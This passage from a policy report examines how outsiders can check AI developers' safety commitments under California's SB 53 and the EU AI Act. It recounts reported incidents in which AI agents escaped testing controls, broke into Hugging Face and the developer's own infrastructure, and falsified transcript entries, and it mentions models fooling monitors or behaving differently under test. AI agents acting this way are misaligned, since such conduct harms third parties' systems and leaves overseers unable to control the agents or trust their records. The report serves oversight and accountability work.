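0.20 × 0.10 / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 3%

False alarms make little difference here. Even if the weaker review never raised one, the chance of a breach after a clean result would still be about 15%.

The 30% is also an average, and some breaches are far easier to catch than others. Suppose a third of possible breaches happen in public, like a missing system card, and the review catches 90% of those. The rest happen inside the company, and the review catches none. After a clean result, the chance of a public breach falls from about 7% to under 1%. The chance of an internal breach rises slightly, from 13% to 14%, because the review always comes back clean when the breach is internal. Repeating the review every quarter wouldn't help find internal breaches, since it would miss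 them each time.

### Models at work inside the company

Much of what a public review misses is how the developer uses its own models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. A model doing this work may have access to the company's weights and training systems. If it were misaligned or compromised by an attacker, it could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the data used to train its successors.

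Under one definition, a model is internally deployed if it does work that materially shapes the company's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that also writes the company's training code.

They propose 15 questions for developers to answer, in four areas. The table gives some of them:

| Area | Examples of questions | What the answers would help an outsider judge |
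|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones? What share of the computing for running models internally goes to them? | How dangerous the models might be, and how fast they are improving |
| Use | What tasks do they do? Do they run without human direction for minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training process does an expert review? | How much damage an internal accident could do |
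| Safeguards | What monitoring is in place? Has the company tested whether a model can consistently fool the monitors? | Whether the protections have faced a serious test |
| Governance | Who has access? Which uses does the company prohibit? How does it respond to worrying behaviour? | Which internal rules a reviewer could later check |

Developers have reasons not to answer all of these questions in public. Rivals could learn about a new model months early, or speed up their own work after seeing a company shift its computing towards internal use. Attackers, or the models themselves, could use details of safeguards to get around them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. They also suggest updating benchmark scores after each major change to an internal model or every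 90 days, whichever comes first.

Some developers already disclose information about their internal use of AI. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has written that its researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training of Codex models. But each company chose what to reveal. The European code requires a Model Report to describe how a model has been used, including to develop and oversee other models, and California requires summaries of the risks. Neither specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose.

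According to the text of SB 53 archived by AGORA, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule and informs the office in writing.

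Only officials with a specific need to know may read the internal-use summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made the risk assessments public, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The office must report on safety incidents every year in aggregate, but the law doesn't require a similar report on the summaries, so the public may not even learn how many the office received.

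The three months between summaries is also a long time in this field. The whole 69-day episode behind the break-in at Hugging Face could fit in that gap.

The public can still check what a developer says about internal use. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company manages the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The law also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A checker should save such statements with their dates. If a company writes that it monitors all internal agents and a later investigation finds that it monitored half of them, the statement may have broken the law.

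### Unreleased models and stolen weights

A log of releases omits models that the developer never releases. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI research model, and California did not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for that model while it stayed inside the company.

Developers sometimes disclose a model's internal use later. For example, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". A checker can add that period to the log and ask which policy was in force then, and which of its safeguards applied before the public knew about the model. This works only if the company eventually discusses the model, and it may never publish anything about one it abandons after six months of internal use.

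Outsiders know even less about whether anyone has stolen a model's weights. A large developer in California must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, so the public can check that a description exists. But the law requires the developer to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury, or if the incident qualifies on other grounds. If a company discovered that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights, and nobody was hurt, this part of the law would not require it to tell the state.

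### The break-in that California's law did not cover

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

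| Incident | Further condition | How the Hugging Face break-in compares |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or copies model weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results | No reported harm on the scale in the law's definition |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury results | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
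| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most people would call the break-in a loss of control, but the law's definitions suggest why it did not qualify. Two of the four categories of reportable incident require physical injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk.

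The category for deception is harder to dismiss. The outside reviewers found that agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But the state would also have to find that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Since the agents seemed mainly to be looking for information about how OpenAI would score them, an official could reasonably decide either way.

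Lawmakers narrowed the definition of an incident late in the process. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, one change meant to address opposition limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. Such a rule excludes near misses, which can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

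If the law had covered the break-in, and the reporting period had started with the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 3 August. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

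That definition would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that broke into only its own developer's systems, because no third party would be involved. OpenAI's agents had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and those intrusions alone would not have counted. A better rule would include them, since an agent that can defeat its developer's controls may be able to do more damage later. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California still needed, among other things, to get enough information about serious incidents to the government.

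Many events may go unreported. California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI responded that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

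If the state's account is right, even an official with subpoenas struggled to get a full list, so a checker relying on system cards would have had little chance of getting one.

The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from 1 January 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. A low number would be weak evidence that little had gone wrong, since the report could omit the Hugging Face break-in and every other event outside the four categories. Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

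### Who can blow the whistle

An employee can reveal a breach that no public document would show. California's SB 53 relies heavily on such disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

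SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate. The report must concern a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Since the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, it can protect a covered employee who reports a broken commitment.

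The protections are fairly strong for the people who have them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee proves that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Courts can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

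Critics object that the law's whistleblower protections cover too few people. Lawmakers removed contractors before the bill passed, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards. The people best placed to notice a problem may not work on risk. For example, an engineer who maintains servers might be the first to see an agent using a password it should not have.

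That engineer has some protection, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for other employees. The general law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be violations of law to the authorities. The gap is mostly in reports of dangers that break no rule:

| Who reports | A violation of SB 53, including a broken framework commitment | A catastrophic danger that breaks no rule |
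|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for incident risk | Protected by SB 53 | Protected by SB 53 |
| Other employees | Protected by the general law | Not protected by SB 53 |
| Contractors | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

This gap makes the narrow definition of an incident a more serious problem. If the engineer learns that an agent has broken into another company, but the developer followed its framework and nobody was hurt, the developer may have no duty under SB 53 to report the event, and the law doesn't protect the engineer for reporting the danger. It also doesn't protect anyone for going to a journalist or a watchdog group, although they do most of the public checking.

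Whistleblowing works best when many people know about a breach. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. (This figure is invented.) With 50 people, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With five people, it is about 10%. Silence can therefore strengthen a clean review. If 50 people would have known about a breach and none has come forward, the 16% chance from the earlier example falls to about 6%:

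0.20 × 0.70 × 0.36 / (0.20 × 0.70 × 0.36 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 6%

If just five people would have known, it falls only to 14%. The attorney general could reason this way, but the public usually couldn't, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. An outside checker who hears nothing can't tell whether nobody reported a breach or somebody reported one in confidence. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymized annual figures, which might help a little.

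### Evidence that rival states can share

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI together face all these blind spots, and another government may also be helping to hide a breach. If two rivals agree, for example, to test every advanced model for its ability to help build weapons before releasing it widely, each will want to know whether the other is running the tests.

Public products and published policies are the easiest place to start. Each side can read the other's policies and, where the product is on sale, test it without asking permission. Neither has to admit inspectors or reveal anything it has not already made public. Each can also show the evidence to allies without exposing a spy or a secret surveillance method.

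But this evidence covers only what the other side has chosen to show. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the problem into four tasks. Two concern computing that a state has declared, and two concern computing that it may have left out:

| What a state would need to establish | What public products and policies reveal |
|---|---|
| The other side produced its declared models, and their outputs, in the way it claims | Very little, because a finished product does not show how its developer trained it |
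| Those models have the properties it claims, such as a low score on a test of dangerous abilities | Something, but only about the public version |
| Known data centres do only the work it has declared | Nothing |
| It has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips | Nothing |

Testing the public version has limits, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Secret projects are a larger problem. A government could release one carefully tested model while training a more dangerous one at a military site. The public model would pass, and the published policy might accurately describe how it was handled. A government with no secret project would leave the same record, so a rival that put the chance of a secret project at 20% before reading it should still put it at 20% afterwards.

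Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information (facts that anyone can gather from public sources) as supplements to stronger methods.

### What inspections and hardware checks would add

Stronger methods would give states evidence about computing itself. Inspectors could confirm that a declared data centre contains the chips its owner listed, and that nobody has tampered with monitoring equipment. Inspection requires little new technology, but the host government must consent to it.

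Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could eventually provide meaningful evidence without the others. Whistleblower programmes are the most ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The other five vary widely:

| Method | What it would add | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | Records of what the chips did, for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but technical problems remain and states might have to replace insecure chips |
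| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | A comparison of actual use with declared use | Some could work with existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | A check that the declared work accounts for all the computing | Engineers could add them to existing sites, but technical problems remain |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Simple and familiar, but skilled liars could defeat them |
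| National intelligence | Evidence that a state may gather without the other's cooperation | Established, but third parties would find it hard to verify |

A hypothetical data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner declares work that accounts for 6.5 million. The missing 700,000 chip-hours would be enough to run 1,000 chips on a secret project for about 29 days. Sensors that estimate total use to within 1% would reveal the gap, but if they are accurate only to within 10%, it could be a measurement error.

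These methods cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so they miss smaller ones. Chip-based methods also cannot find a site that nobody knows about, and neither can the data-centre devices proposed in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*. Somebody still has to discover undeclared sites, perhaps through intelligence or a whistleblower.

Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states will be able to evade the chip-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. They recommend pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the equipment before anyone relies on it. They also warn that verification could expose secrets or concentrate power unless governments restrain it.

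Trust in suppliers could be a particular problem for the United States and China. Chip features are useful for verification only if each side believes the manufacturer has not secretly weakened them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, the American Treasury secretary said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips as China tries to build its own supply. If each country relies on its own chips, each will have to trust its rival's hardware to verify compliance.

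### What the United States and China agreed

China and the US made their first AI agreement of the autumn in September 2026, deciding to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

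An incident channel could help in a crisis. If an AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital from an American server, China could ask the United States whether the attack was deliberate. But the channel would give China no way to verify the answer, and a secret accident would come to light through it only if one government chose to mention it.

President Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that competition between the countries would not affect the agreement.

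Reuters' account of his remarks mentions no inspections, exchange of records or other way to check compliance. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

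A checker would have trouble listing this agreement as a commitment because its trigger and required action are both unclear. Bessent referred at different points to "any military decisions" and to major military operations, which are very different triggers. The agreement requires a human to be "involved", but that could mean approving each target or switching on a system that then chooses hundreds of targets itself.

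Even if the rules were worded precisely, evidence of compliance would be hard to obtain. Outsiders could learn nothing about how an army uses AI from public products and company safety policies. The records of who approved a strike would probably be classified, and outsiders might not be able to tell a strike that a machine ordered by itself from one that an officer approved.

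## What happens after an apparent breach is found

Finding an apparent breach has no automatic consequence. A watchdog group can't fine a developer or make it hand over records, so the outcome depends on whether the developer corrects itself, customers and journalists notice, or an authority with legal powers acts.

### From a finding to a referral

Before publishing, the checker should write to the developer about the finding. The checker should quote the commitment, identify the version of the policy in force, set out the evidence, and ask a question the developer can answer with a date or a document. "When did you finish the assessment?" leaves less room for a general assurance than "Do you comply with your framework?" The checker should also set a deadline, perhaps ten working days, and say that the finding will be published after that with or without a reply.

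The published account should include the saved policy, the evidence, the grade and the developer's full reply. It should leave out anything an attacker could use, such as a working jailbreak. It should also separate the facts from the legal conclusion, which a court might reject.

Next, the checker can refer the finding to an authority, if one has power over the promise. Breaking a voluntary pledge, such as the one made in Seoul, may not violate any law. Promises covered by SB 53 fall to California's attorney general, and in Europe the authority is the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Act gives businesses that build on a model, but not watchdogs, a formal right to complain about its developer. Watchdogs can still send in their evidence. The most helpful part of a referral may be a list of records for the authority to request. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, that list would start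 with the Safety Advisory Group's decision on the model.

Finally, the checker follows up on the developer's response. OpenAI responded to that dispute by promising to clarify the wording in future versions of its framework, so the checker adds the promise to the list of commitments and looks for the change in the next version. If a developer later produces a record showing that it complied, the checker should publish the correction as prominently as the original finding.

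### What an authority can demand

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements about compliance or failure to follow its own framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the attorney general enforces the penalty. Nobody else can sue for it, although whistleblowers can sue over violations of their own rights.

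The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The rules had applied to new models for a year, but until then the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them.

| | Watchdog | California's attorney general | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal records | Can ask | Can issue a subpoena | Can demand documents, and fine a developer that refuses or misleads it |
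| Access to the model | As a customer, or by agreement | Through a court case | Can demand access for an evaluation, including to source code |
| Changes in conduct | Can apply public pressure | Can ask a court for an order | Can require safeguards, or restrict or recall a model |
| Money | None | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, if a court agrees | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

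The Commission enforces the Act, not the developer's framework. A signatory that ignores its framework does not automatically breach the Act, but it loses an easy way to show that it complies.

California's investigation of OpenAI shows the value and limits of investigative powers. In September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and his office served a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of about a third of them. The state says, however, that the subpoena had not yet produced full details.

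Several other states also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### The Midas Project's allegations

No authority has announced any action on the Midas Project's February and September 2026 allegations against OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's formal investigation concerns the break-in. In its subpoena announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the department says it is also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. That could include SB 53 and the missing risk tiers, but the department does not say so.

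The lack of an announcement doesn't show that OpenAI complied with the law. Authorities often investigate in private, and they may decline to pursue a weak or minor case without deciding whether the company broke the law. A checker should record the referral as "no public action" and give the date.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisance, which is interference with rights that the public shares. That page does not cite SB 53.

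Part of this case rests on the claim that OpenAI did not follow the safety practices it described publicly. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the state, OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

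The outcome may depend on what the company's assurances meant. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) mentions testimony in which METR and similar groups told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could describe automated monitoring as constant oversight, and a reader might reasonably think this meant people were watching.

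The nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise. It concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing posed to other people's computers, so OpenAI could lose on this claim even if it showed that every statement was accurate.

OpenAI has so far responded through the press. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a spokesperson argued other labs face the same problem and pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. This response concerns OpenAI's conduct after the break-in and doesn't address whether its earlier assurances were false, which the state has to prove.

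The state wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money improperly obtained, surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents, the maximum would be small:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

If it counted one violation for each of a million misled customers (an invented number), the maximum would be enormous:

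1,000,000 × $2,500 × 2 = $5 billion

No ruling had been reported by early December, and the state's account of events remains an allegation.

Bonta said earlier, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), that his office had secured concessions from OpenAI during its corporate restructuring, including that "safety will be prioritized". This commitment would be very hard to test because it names no action that OpenAI must take.

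### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

Four days before Bonta, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court, also under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models.

In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the nonprofit plaintiffs argue that the companies' warnings about AI are true and that building the systems anyway is unlawful. Their case has little to do with broken safety promises, whereas Bonta argues that OpenAI's reassurances were false. The plaintiffs quote the companies' warnings at length in the introduction and comment that the defendants "are not wrong". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper discusses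 harms severe enough to "permanently destroy humanity".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. A developer could do both while fully following its safety framework. A ruling for the plaintiffs would therefore cover much more than compliance with such frameworks, and if they lost, that would not show that any developer had kept its promises.

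To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, each nonprofit must also show that it lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement that applies to private plaintiffs but not to Bonta. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, the day after the suit began, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### A duty that may reward vague promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework but lets the developer decide most of what the framework says. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Critics can argue that if the state can punish a company for breaking a precise promise but not for making a vague one, lawyers will advise the company to be vague. The most careful developer, with the most detailed framework, would then have the most ways to break the law.

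The size of the penalty matters here, and it is small. The table compares the maximum penalties for a company at SB 53's revenue threshold and for a hypothetical one with revenue of $10 billion, treating a euro as a dollar for simplicity:

| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | EU fine |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $15 million (3%) |
| $10 billion | $1 million (0.01%) | $300 million (3%) |

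The smaller company earns $1 million in about 17.5 hours, and the larger one in 53 minutes. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases in the Midas Project's September complaint, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. That alone would not deter a company that stood to gain tens of millions by launching a model a week early.

But a small penalty also gives a company little reason to be vague. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of missing a commitment, and that the state could prove the breach 60% of the time if the wording were precise and 5% of the time if it were vague. (These figures are invented.) The expected penalties are:

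Precise: 0.10 × 0.60 × $1,000,000 = $60,000

Vague: 0.10 × 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

Vague wording saves the company $55,000, which is trivial at this scale. If the maximum penalty were $300 million, it would save $16.5 million. Raising SB 53's penalties without changing anything else would therefore deter breaches more, but also make vague promises more attractive. Bad publicity and lawsuits probably influence companies more than the penalty does, but they are also easier to avoid when nobody can prove a breach.

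Europe's higher fines create less of this problem because the AI Act imposes its own duties. A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, however the developer words its framework.

### Whether developers have become vaguer

Some evidence fits the critics' argument. xAI dropped its numerical limit on dishonesty six months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI hedged its promise on risk tiers in the framework it wrote to meet legal duties. Unclear wording also made it easier for OpenAI to defend itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

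The evidence that the law caused this is weaker. Developers were already loosening their policies in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic gave other reasons for its large revision of February 2026. Zhu's before-and-after comparison covers too few revisions to settle whether the law was the cause. No penalty under SB 53 has been announced, so any effect so far would come from fear of enforcement.

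Precise promises also have commercial value, because vague assurances may not win the trust of customers, investors and governments. The suit against OpenAI illustrates another problem with relying on vagueness. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on any misleading public statement, including ones outside the framework, so a developer that writes a cautious framework and then advertises robust monitoring could still be sued over the advertising.

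### The case for "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 judge it by a different standard. In their report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues start from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to produce the evidence that later rules will need. Companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check those disclosures. The practices can change with the technology, without a new law each time.

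On this view, a vague framework is disappointing but still informative, because it shows lawmakers where letting companies choose their own rules isn't enough. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that as California puts the law into effect, it must still decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

One writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These organisations have a stake in the answer, so readers should know about the ties, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

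SB 53 has produced some useful evidence. OpenAI published a framework to comply with the law, and the framework included loss of control as a category. The Midas Project then complained that assessments in that category were missing from the system cards. Without the law, outsiders would have had no such promise to compare with the system cards.

SB 53 contributed much less on the most serious incident of the year, though, because it didn't require anyone to report the break-in. "Trust but verify" can't generate much evidence about events that nobody has to report.

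OpenAI's proposals of August 2026 would fill part of that gap. According to Constantin, it was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

OpenAI may have mixed motives for requesting more regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that the extra costs could form a "moat" protecting established developers from smaller rivals. Kimura accepts that the rules might both favour OpenAI and be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument about costs in 2025, when it told the governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Lawmakers could reduce the burden on small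 companies by applying the new duties only to developers above the existing revenue threshold.

The proposals are also relevant to the problem of vague promises, whatever OpenAI's reasons for being vague. A legal duty to monitor models in training would be the same for every covered developer. The state could then act against a company that left a training run unmonitored, even if the company's framework had never mentioned monitoring.
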